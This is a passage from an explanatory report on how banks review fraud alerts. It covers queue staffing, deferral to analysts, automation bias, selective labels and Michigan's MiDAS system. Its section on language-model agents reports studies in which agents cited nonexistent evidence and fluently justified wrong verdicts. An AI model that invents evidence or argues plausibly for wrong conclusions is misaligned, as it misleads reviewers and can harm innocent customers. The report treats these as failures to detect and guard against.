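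An expiry time also shifts the burden of an analyst shortage from honest customers to the bank. Customers no longer wait indefinitely to use their accounts, but the bank loses money whenever a freeze lapses and it has to refund the fraud it released, which gives it a reason to hire more analysts. US law on electronic transfers creates the same incentive when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, and can take up to 45 calendar days only if it provisionally credits the disputed amount, which the customer can then spend.

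That incentive works only if the bank obeys the rule. The CFPB found more than 5,860 cases in which U.S. Bank gave the required credit after the ten-day deadline or not at all. Software that lifts freezes automatically when they expire is more reliable because overworked employees do not have to remember to do it. The bank should still prevent staff from renewing hundreds of freezes with one click, for instance by requiring a written reason for each renewal.

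A freeze should not lapse automatically once an analyst suspects that the money comes from crime, because the law may then forbid the bank from releasing it. A thief who still has the customer's password can also wait for the freeze to end and order the transfer again. Before an unreviewed freeze lapses, the system should therefore at least cancel the suspicious payment and require new login details.

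## Designing the review queue

A bank that reviews alerts before acting on them, or lets unreviewed freezes lapse, needs its analysts to reach each alert in time. Whether they do depends on how quickly alerts arrive, how quickly the team can review them and which ones it opens first. When the team has little spare capacity, a small change in staffing can lengthen the wait from minutes to days.

### Staffing and waiting times

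At the invented bank's looser threshold, reviewing 10,800 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes 1,800 hours. After breaks, meetings and training, an analyst may have seven productive hours a day, so the bank needs about 257 analysts on duty. At the stricter threshold, it needs about 38 analysts to review 1,600 alerts a day. Fraud continues at weekends, so if each analyst works five days a week, the bank has to employ about 53 people to have 38 on duty every day, before allowing for holidays.

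A team of 38 analysts is still slightly too small. It can review 1,596 alerts a day, but an average of 1,600 arrive, so the backlog never clears. A team whose capacity exactly matched the average would also fall behind, because alerts arrive unevenly and analysts can't use an idle hour in the morning to review alerts that arrive in the evening.

Queueing theory has a simple formula for the delay. If *a* alerts arrive per day on average and the team can review *m* per day, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

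mean time = 1 / (*m* − *a*)

With 1,600 arrivals a day and a capacity of 1,700, the average alert takes a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes. With a capacity of 1,620, it takes a twentieth of a day, or 72 minutes. Cutting capacity by less than 5% therefore makes the average alert take five times as long. The same formula can be used to calculate how much time each additional analyst would save.

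| Analysts on duty | Alerts they can review in a day | Mean time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1,596 | None; the backlog keeps growing |
| 39 | 1,638 | 38 minutes |
| 40 | 1,680 | 18 minutes |
| 42 | 1,764 | 9 minutes |

A queue that seems under control with 39 analysts grows by about 46 alerts a day if two of them fall ill. If a computer failure stops all reviews for half a day, about 800 alerts pile up. Clearing them takes eight days if the team has spare capacity for 100 alerts a day, and 40 days if it has spare capacity for 20.

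The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly around a constant average, and that one pooled team works day and night, taking the oldest alert first. It also treats the team as a single reviewer who finishes an alert in under a minute. A more realistic version, with 12 analysts always on duty who each take about ten minutes per alert, gives 21 and 79 minutes instead of 14 and 72. Real queues are often slower than either version predicts, because a wave of fraud produces many alerts at once and most analysts work during the day.

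Splitting the review team also adds delay, because one group can be idle while the other has a backlog. If the bank divides the team with a capacity of 1,700 into two equal groups and gives each half of the alerts, the mean time doubles to 29 minutes. Specialists may still be worth having if they are faster or more accurate, but the bank should account for the extra delay.

The timing of shifts can matter more than the number of hours. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Brazil's instant payments and matched analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived. With the same total hours and a fixed rule for raising alerts, the share of alerts that expired before anyone reviewed them fell from 52% to 2%. The size of this effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that every bank follows the same rule. However, a bank can easily check its own shifts against its alert times.

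### Which alert to review first

Suppose three alerts are waiting and the model's scores are accurate probabilities of fraud. Alert A is a €200 card payment by a customer who has another account. Alert B is the €3,900 transfer at 10:40 p.m. Alert C is a €1,000 transfer from a customer's only account, the day before her rent is due.

| | Alert A | Alert B | Alert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
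| Amount at risk | €200 | €3,900 | €1,000 |
| Harm from a freeze if the customer is honest | €20 | €100 | €500 |
| Expected loss to fraud | €190 | €2,340 | €300 |
| Expected harm to an honest customer | €1 | €40 | €350 |

Ordering by score gives A, B, C. Ordering by expected loss (the score times the amount at risk) gives B, C, A. Ordering by expected harm (the chance that the customer is honest times the harm to her) gives C, B, A.

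The right order depends on whether the accounts are already frozen. If they are still open, a delay gives thieves more time, so the analyst should start with B. If they are frozen, the money is safe and a delay mainly hurts honest customers, so she should start with C. A bank that freezes some accounts before review and others only after it should not put all its alerts in one list sorted by expected loss, because among customers whose accounts are frozen, those with the least money would wait longest.

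Sorting alerts by score is simple, but it puts first the ones that the analyst is most likely to confirm. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a similar queue, in which social media posts wait for human moderators. They point out that a review is most valuable when it could change the outcome. Such cases are often borderline, but they can also belong to a type for which the model's average is clear and individual cases vary widely. For a bank, large transfers by home buyers might be an example.

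Review time should also affect the order. Suppose all three accounts are open and thieves would empty them equally quickly. If the analyst needs two minutes to review A and 30 minutes to review B, she prevents €95 of expected loss per minute by reviewing A and €78 by reviewing B. She should therefore review A first, although it has much less money at stake.

Any strict order can leave some alerts at the bottom indefinitely. When the team is near capacity, new urgent alerts keep arriving before anyone reaches the old minor ones. The bank can prevent this by raising an alert's priority as it waits, or by reserving some of each shift for the oldest alerts.

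### Assigning cases to reviewers

One analyst may be good at spotting hacked accounts and another at recognising money mules. In *learning to defer*, a model estimates how likely it and each available analyst are to be right about a case, then assigns the case accordingly. A simpler method, *rejection learning*, sends analysts the cases on which the model is least confident, without estimating whether they would do any better.

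If one analyst is best at everything, the basic version of learning to defer would send her every case, so practical methods need workload limits. They also need data on analysts' past decisions, but banks rarely have several people's verdicts on the same alert.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset for testing such methods. It contains a million synthetic bank account applications, which an earlier project generated from anonymised real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst's probability of error depends on the details of the application and, in most cases, on the model's score. Some analysts follow the score closely, some consider only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

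The researchers tested 300 scenarios with different workload limits, absences and teams. In their version of rejection learning, the system automatically declined the top 5% of applications by score, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts reached their workload limits, and accepted the rest. Two other methods predicted each analyst's errors and assigned cases to minimise the expected cost.

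Random assignment did better than both of these methods in every listed setting with a mixed team. Scores counted each missed fraud as one and each honest applicant declined as about a twentieth, so lower scores are better. The model alone scored 918, random assignment between 746 and 768, and the two learned methods between 765 and 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors reliably. One of the learned methods scored best when the whole team followed the model closely, used only a few details or was biased against older applicants, perhaps because such analysts are easier to predict.

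Human review reduced the total cost by about 18% under random assignment but did not reduce the relative disadvantage of older applicants. The model alone wrongly declined older applicants at about three times the rate of younger ones, and the ratio was slightly higher with random assignment to a mixed team.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) had more success with DeCCaF, a method they describe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It trains one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether a particular analyst will judge a case correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's verdict for each past case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, within each analyst's workload limit, so that the best mule specialist's time isn't used up on easy cases that happen to come first.

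The tests of DeCCaF used the same synthetic applications, with nine simulated analysts, two alert rates and three assumptions about the relative cost of errors. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In a central scenario, the errors per 100 alerts cost as much as 4.6 missed frauds with the model alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth, where wrongly declining an applicant cost the least.

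DeCCaF may have beaten random assignment where the earlier methods did not because it had more data on each analyst. It learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, whereas *FiFAR* divided four months of alerts among 50 analysts. A bank with high staff turnover could also have too little data on each analyst. More fundamentally, both studies simulate analysts with formulas, which cannot phone a customer or find a note in another system. The studies therefore test how to distribute cases but not what human investigation adds.

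Assigning cases by skill also makes it harder to assess the analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her error rate may be higher than a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. These cases would also help the bank show how well its analysts perform on ordinary alerts.

Later work removes some of the earlier assumptions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy vary with how much work she has already done and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns each reviewer's abilities while the system is running. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without training a separate assignment model.

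Other methods account for the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) propose sending a case to an expert only if the expected loss from a model error exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay that one more case causes for the others. This means fewer cases are referred when the queue is long. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, assuming that the experts were always right. It helped when cases built up, but not when experts could finish each one before the next arrived.

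A bank should be careful about copying this rule. During a wave of fraud, it would send fewer cases to people, and the model alone would release or freeze the rest. Criminals might also trigger hundreds of harmless alerts to fill the queue before a theft. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that earlier research on deferral under limited capacity omits central features of instant payments, such as decision deadlines and irreversible transfers.

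### Language-model agents in the queue

A bank can also shorten the queue by having a language model prepare each case. Such a system may collect the records, summarise them, recommend a verdict or draft a report to the authorities. The analyst then starts with a case file instead of just an alert.

Analysts at OCBC liked this arrangement. Three of them worked full-time for a month on alerts with machine-written explanations, and Zhang and colleagues report that the explanations made triage less mentally demanding. The explanations also pointed to warning signs that the analysts did not usually monitor, including in cases where little money had moved so far. This feedback is useful but does not measure whether the explanations were accurate or led to better decisions.

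*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tested accuracy on synthetic money-laundering alerts. A language model working only from an alert summary and some transactions caught 60% of the suspicious cases, with 31% precision. A conventional model that analysed the network of transactions caught 71%, with 46% precision. Of the items of evidence the language model cited, 38% did not exist.

The language model did much better when the system gave it a fixed set of records and policies, rejected citations to anything else and checked its figures. The full version of the system also tested whether the recommendation changed when a key fact changed. It caught 75% of the suspicious cases with a precision of 53%, and only 2% of its citations were invented, but the cited evidence didn't support about 12% of the sentences in its explanations.

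In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent the uncertain cases from a conventional fraud model. The agent could look up the transaction, the reasons for the model's score, the connected accounts and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the conventional model alone. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, but it gave a coherent explanation each time.

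*FAA Framework* (2025) presents far better results for a system that investigates card-fraud alerts and writes reports on them. Using only the evidence in those reports, another language model classified the cases with an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of frauds caught) of 98–99%. Results this high may depend on the data. Sharma found that fraud in a widely used synthetic dataset was almost trivial to detect from an accidental pattern in the senders' account balances, and had to remove those fields to get a meaningful test.

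Newer models may well reach better verdicts than those in these tests. A bank would still need to measure this on its own cases, because Sharma's agent justified its wrong decisions as fluently as its correct ones. An analyst who reads only the explanations has little chance of spotting the wrong ones.

The reviewer should concentrate on what the agent's text cannot establish by itself. She can open the records behind the two or three facts that matter most, look for relevant information that the agent did not collect, and contact the customer where the law allows. The system can make this easier by listing evidence for and against fraud separately and linking each claim to a record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which covers cybersecurity alerts, describes a useful design. A component without a language model retrieves and logs the records, and the system challenges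 the agent's conclusion in a separate context before making a final decision.

If case files reduce the average review from ten minutes to four, the 1,600 alerts from the stricter threshold would need about 15 analysts instead of 38. But if a bank cuts staff on the assumption that analysts will only read summaries, they will have no time to check the records. It is safer to measure how long a proper review takes with the new files before setting staffing levels.

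Drafting reports to the financial intelligence unit is a more natural use of these systems, because an analyst can first decide whether the case is suspicious. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) divides the drafting among specialised agents that plan the report, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check compliance. The paper warns that language models can invent facts. An invented detail could mislead investigators about an innocent person, so the analyst still has to compare the draft with the file.

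### Escalation and second reviewers

An analyst may need to escalate an alert to a senior colleague if the evidence conflicts, if the freeze would stop a company from paying its staff, or if she cannot decide. A disagreement between the fraud model and an investigating agent may be another reason to escalate. Given Sharma's results, the bank should send such cases to a person rather than let the agent overrule the model.

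Escalated cases form another queue, which banks can easily understaff. If analysts escalate 10% of the 1,600 daily alerts and each takes a senior colleague 30 minutes, that is 80 hours of work a day, enough for 11 or 12 people. If the bank has only five, the hardest cases will wait the longest. Banks should measure waiting time from the original alert, so that escalating a case doesn't reset it.

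A bank may also require two people to approve every freeze. Suppose each reviewer approves a freeze for 95% of the compromised accounts and 10% of the honest ones. At the stricter threshold, one reviewer would freeze 570 compromised accounts and 100 honest ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently checked these 670 cases, the bank would freeze about 540 compromised accounts and ten honest ones. The second review would spare 90 honest customers a freeze, but it would leave about 30 more compromised accounts open and require another 16 analysts.

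A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Both may lack the same record, or the second may simply agree with the first unless they enter their verdicts separately. The bank could use double review only for freezes of whole accounts and for a random sample of other cases, which would measure how often reviewers disagree.

Requiring two analysts to approve the release of an account stops more thefts than requiring one, but it also keeps more honest customers frozen. If each analyst would correctly release 90% of honest customers, and their errors are independent, both would approve release for only 81%.

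### Time limits and default outcomes

Every queue needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. Without that rule, the outcome depends on the software's default, which may leave an account frozen.

The average waiting time is a poor guide to how many alerts will miss the limit. In the simple queueing model, waits vary widely around the mean. With a mean of 14 minutes, about 12% of alerts take longer than 30 minutes, the limit for daytime payment holds in Brazil. With a mean of 72 minutes, about 66% take longer than that. The share that actually expires would be lower, because each expired alert leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the others. But a bank that reports only its average could be letting many suspicious payments through without review.

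The default for a case that no one has reviewed in time should depend on the type of case. If the law allows the bank either to pay or to refuse a held payment, it might refuse only the payments with the highest scores. Automatic release is usually fairer for an account frozen without a confirmed suspicion of crime, as long as the bank takes the precautions against a returning thief. If a manager does not answer an analyst's request to release an account within a set time, the request should go to someone else or take effect automatically.

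Brazil sets different time limits for different measures. Besides the short hold on outgoing payments, Zeimarani and colleagues describe a precautionary block that the receiving bank can place on suspicious incoming money for up to 72 hours. Banks can also mark a customer as suspected of fraud in a shared directory, where the mark lasts five years. Under rules from September 2026, the customer can contest the mark and must receive a decision within seven days. Money in a precautionary block becomes available again if the bank does nothing, but the customer has to act to remove the mark.

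The bank should record expired cases separately from decided ones. If it counts expired cases as "released after review", its figures will overstate how many cases people examined. A sudden increase in expiries is also a clear sign that the team is too small or works the wrong hours.

### Feeding reviewed cases back into training

Analysts' verdicts can help train the next version of the fraud model. If analysts keep releasing customers who have just changed phones, the model can learn to treat a new phone as less suspicious. But the verdicts cover only alerts that the model raised and someone reviewed.

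*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. Suppose thieves start making payments of €40, which the model scores as low risk. Analysts never see these payments, so their verdicts contain no examples of the new fraud, and retraining on those verdicts may lower the model's risk scores for small payments even further.

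Theft from a customer is easier to discover than money laundering, because the victim often reports it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that such reports can take days or weeks to arrive, while an investigation takes between minutes and days. A money mule has no reason to report himself, so a missed mule may stay labeled as an honest customer in the data for years.

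Blocked payments cause the opposite problem. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a firm never verifies whether a transaction it classified as fraud was actually fraudulent, but eventually learns of fraud among the transactions it accepted. If the firm trains a model on its own classifications, its false positives become examples of fraud. In the paper's simulation, two groups began with slightly different false-positive rates, and unfairness increased as these errors entered the training data.

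The usual remedy is to review some cases that the model did not flag. *FAA Framework* says that real alert systems routinely send analysts randomly chosen transactions, regardless of score. However, a purely random sample contains very little fraud. At the invented bank's stricter threshold, about one unflagged account in 5,000 is compromised, so analysts who checked 100 unflagged accounts a day would find a compromised one about every 50 days.

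Sampling just below the threshold is more productive. About 9,200 accounts a day score between the looser and stricter thresholds, and 200 of them are compromised. A random sample of 100 would contain about two compromised accounts, each representing about 92 compromised accounts in that range. The bank still needs a smaller sample from the lowest scores, because a new kind of fraud may score far below the threshold. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas et al., 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between catching known kinds of fraud and learning about new ones.

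The deferral methods handle this trade-off differently. Saketos and colleagues' system treats the model as less reliable than it seems until enough expert verdicts show otherwise, so it sends more unfamiliar cases to people. Lykouris and Weng prioritize cases that would teach the model the most, but allow only one of them in the queue at a time so that these cases don't delay urgent ones.

A bank can also measure how well its fraud model performs by withholding some alerts at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes this for hospital software, because knowing the probability that an alert was withheld makes it possible to correct the performance figures. In fraud control, this would mean knowingly letting some thefts go ahead. A bank that normally freezes first could reduce the harm by sending a random share of weak alerts to an analyst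 without freezing the account, and limiting how much money can leave during the review.

The training data should also record how the bank learned each outcome. A customer's confirmation that she did not order a transfer is much stronger evidence than an analyst's unsupported agreement with the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill some of the gaps, but agreement is less informative if all the experts saw the same score. The expiry of a hold or freeze does not establish whether there was fraud. Recording it as "not fraud" would train the model to treat cases that analysts were too busy to open as harmless.

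## Automation bias in the review of fraud alerts

An analyst who reaches every alert in time may still accept the model's output without checking it, and so approve freezes she should refuse. This tendency, called automation bias, is hard to spot in a fraud team because, if the model is accurate, an analyst who follows it blindly will approve nearly the same freezes as one who checks each alert carefully.

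### Why an analyst approves a false alert

Suppose the customer really did order the €3,900 transfer, and her file contains a note about her new phone. The analyst freezes the account anyway. There are several possible explanations:

- She read the note but trusted the score of 0.97 more. In the terms of *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, this is strong automation bias.
- She never opened the note, although it was one click away, because the score seemed to settle the matter. The same article classes this as weak automation bias and considers it similar to complacency, which is a failure to monitor a system that usually works.
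- It was her 150th alert of the day, and she was so tired that she would have missed the note with or without a score.
- She already distrusted customers who make large payments at night, so she accepted a score that confirmed her suspicion. She might well have rejected a low one. This is selective agreement with the model.
- The model is right 99 times in 100, she checked as much as that record warrants, and this was the hundredth case. Her trust was justified even though the freeze was wrong.

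Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably. For a bank, distinguishing both from fatigue matters more, because fatigue calls for different remedies. The bank can compare analysts' verdicts on similar cases with and without the fraud score, since a tired analyst will miss relevant details either way.

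Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on a wrong output, for example by freezing an honest customer's account. In an error of omission, she misses something because the model did not flag it. For example, the model might flag a customer's legitimate transfer but not the small card payments a thief is making from the same account. If the analyst checks only the transfer, she will release the account while the thief is still using it. A bank makes the same error on a larger scale if it assumes that every account below the alert threshold is free of fraud.

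People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

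The model's precision affects which mistake an analyst is more likely to make. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system properly. At the invented bank's looser threshold, an analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 93% of the time, so she could easily get into the habit and dismiss a real theft. At OCBC, where analysts confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts, they are more likely to get into the habit of confirming alerts without reading them.

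### Experiments on automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. Participants without the computer monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events it did not flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

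In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to limited attention. They found that people were especially likely to skip checks under a heavy mental load (their review is summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026)). In medicine, a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. An error rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 25%.

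Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

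*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. Such advice can still be worth having if it is right often enough, but a bank that measures only average accuracy would not see what happens to customers when the model is wrong about them.

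Reviewers may also accept a wrong alert because rejecting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. When a correction took extra work, they corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI. An analyst is in a similar position if she can approve a freeze with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it.

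The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that found little or none. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the bias of professional fraud analysts, although an analyst with a daily quota also has an incentive to hurry.

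Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging how much to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but so may self-selection, because cadets choose to attend a military academy and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

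Human involvement can also lead to worse decisions than a good model would make alone. In a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but the resulting decisions were less accurate.

### Two studies of fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts resemble a bank's alert queue more closely, although they concern purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, and analysts decided the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe,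 Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeats the experiment with more cases, a realistic share of fraud, and the option for analysts to escalate cases.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Purchases per condition | 200–300 | 500 |
| Accuracy with data only | 62% | 77% |
| Accuracy with score | 51% | 82% |
| Accuracy with score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% |
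| Average time with data only | 60 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average time with score | 45 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Average time with score and explanation | 43–50 seconds | 58–67 seconds |

The score made analysts faster in both studies, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, it fell to about chance level, which looks like automation bias. However, when analysts could see the score, the average agreement between two of them fell from 77% to 63% on the purchases that all three reviewed. It should have risen if they had simply followed the score. Each condition had only a couple of dozen such purchases, so this is weak evidence either way.

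In the later experiment, accuracy rose mainly because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate purchases. They caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate and caught no fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the share of potential revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as three times the value of the purchase. The loss was 9.5% when analysts worked without the score and 8.9% when they had it, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the same formula, approving every purchase would have cost about 13% if all the purchases were the same size, so the analysts were still useful.

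The explanations listed the six features that most affected the score. In the later study, they slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The analysts did about as well with fake explanations, which listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The real explanations did make the analysts more confident. With one explanation method, they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. A bank that relied on its analysts' opinions of the explanations could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the explanations helped.

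The same three analysts took part in both studies, so the results may reflect their habits. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. Neither study's main results separate cases with misleading scores from those with helpful ones, which a direct test of automation bias would require.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect and penalise benefit fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules, known as logic trees, rather than a trained model. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 or 14 days, the rules treated her as having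 intentionally committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result. The agency demanded $34,475 from one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, including a $28,380 penalty.

The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, as announced in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the software had referred to an investigator. (A higher figure of 93% for automated findings also circulates. The Associated Press (2017) reported it when the agency had reviewed only 22,427 cases.)

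The error rate was about half as high in the cases an investigator reviewed, but human review may not explain the whole difference because the agency did not choose those cases at random. If they had stronger evidence from the start, more of the findings would have been correct even without an investigator.

Some cases also involved little human work. Employees opened both fraud cases against one claimant, Khadija Cole, but the software then moved each from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds. In another claimant's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the records showed automatic changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

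Even when employees made the finding, they could use the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who has to find fraud whenever a questionnaire is missing may see that the result is unfair but must still approve it. Her approval then results from the rules rather than automation bias, so training her to be more sceptical would not help.

A reversal does not always mean that a more attentive reviewer would have decided differently. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made her seem to have worked in weeks when she had not. A reviewer who carefully followed this method, which the federal labour department later disallowed,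 would have made the same error. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant.

The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision proposed by the software. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, and the consultants also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Review on these terms would have pressured examiners to agree with the software.

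According to the court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015 because employees had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. They had recognised the problem from many cases taken together. By then the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), which also reports a $20 million settlement.

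### How to measure rubber-stamping

If a share *e* of alerts is false and reviewers reject a share *o* of all alerts, then a share of at least *e* − *o* leads to wrongful freezes, even if every rejection is correct. At the invented bank's stricter threshold, an override rate of 2% therefore leaves at least 968 honest customers with frozen accounts each day. But if the model had a precision of 99%, only 16 of the 1,600 daily alerts would be false. The same 32 rejections could then include all 16, so the reviewers might be doing their job well, or even rejecting slightly too many alerts.

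A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. The table compares three teams at the stricter threshold, where 600 alerts are correct. The careful team rejects 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the correct ones.

| Team | Override rate | Honest customers frozen | Compromised accounts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a few alerts at random | 2% | 980 | 12 |
| Rejects many alerts at random | 58% | about 420 | about 350 |
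| Reviews carefully | 58% | 100 | 30 |

Even the careful team would do more harm than good reviewing alerts from a 99% precise model if the team's error rates stayed the same. It would spare 14 of the 16 honest customers a freeze but release 79 compromised accounts.

A bank needs to know how often its reviewers reject false alerts and how often they reject correct ones. It can estimate both with planted test cases, which are copies of old alerts with known outcomes. The bank puts these in the normal queue but ensures that the verdicts cannot affect a real customer. The test cases should include correct alerts as well as false ones, or reviewers will learn to reject anything that looks like a test. Some of the files should also contain a fraud that the model did not flag, so that the bank can measure errors of omission.

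Small tests give only rough results. If an analyst rejects 40 of 50 planted false alerts, her true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The bank can measure a whole team more precisely by combining its results. The test cases should also vary in difficulty, because a team that catches every superficial error may still miss a convincing false alert. Planted alerts cannot easily test how well an analyst investigates by phone, since there is no real customer to call.

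In a blind second review, another analyst assesses a real alert without seeing the score or the first analyst's verdict. If analysts who see the score approve 95% of a random sample of freezes and blind reviewers approve only 70% of the same sample, the score may be influencing the first group. Investigating the disagreements in depth can then show which group was right more often.

Simple agreement rates can mislead. Two analysts who each approve 98% of alerts at random will agree on about 96% of them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

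kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. When the analysts in the study by Jesus and colleagues could see the score, their 63% agreement gave a kappa of −0.02.

Time per case is useful mainly for finding reviews that cannot have been genuine, such as 40 approvals in a minute. A short review is not necessarily bad, since the professionals in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study averaged less than a minute when they had the score. Checking whether an analyst spends longer on difficult cases and which records she opens is more informative. As the Michigan files illustrate, the log should also distinguish actions by staff from actions by software.

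### Remedies for automation bias

One promising remedy is to hide the score until the analyst has recorded a provisional verdict. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The bank also learns how often the score changes an analyst's verdict, and whether the change is usually an improvement. The main drawback is the extra time. If working without the score adds 28 seconds per case, as in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, reviewing 1,600 alerts a day takes about 12 more hours, or roughly two extra analysts.

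Even when the score is hidden, the analyst knows that the model raised an alert. The bank can reduce the influence of this knowledge by mixing some randomly chosen, unflagged accounts into the queue. It should still show her the score eventually, because the score may reflect something that she missed.

Requiring analysts to give reasons may encourage them to look for evidence. But if they must give reasons only when they reject a freeze, approving it is less work, and the annotation experiment suggests that they would then correct fewer errors. A bank that wants to reduce wrongful freezes should require at least as much justification for approving a freeze as for rejecting one.

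Explanations help when they make the model's output easy to check. An explanation such as "new phone registered yesterday", with a link to the record, lets the analyst verify the fact in seconds and ask the customer about it, whereas "device risk added 0.31 to the score" gives her nothing to verify. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, conclude that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and can even reinforce misplaced trust. They recommend designing explanations that prompt users to verify the output themselves.

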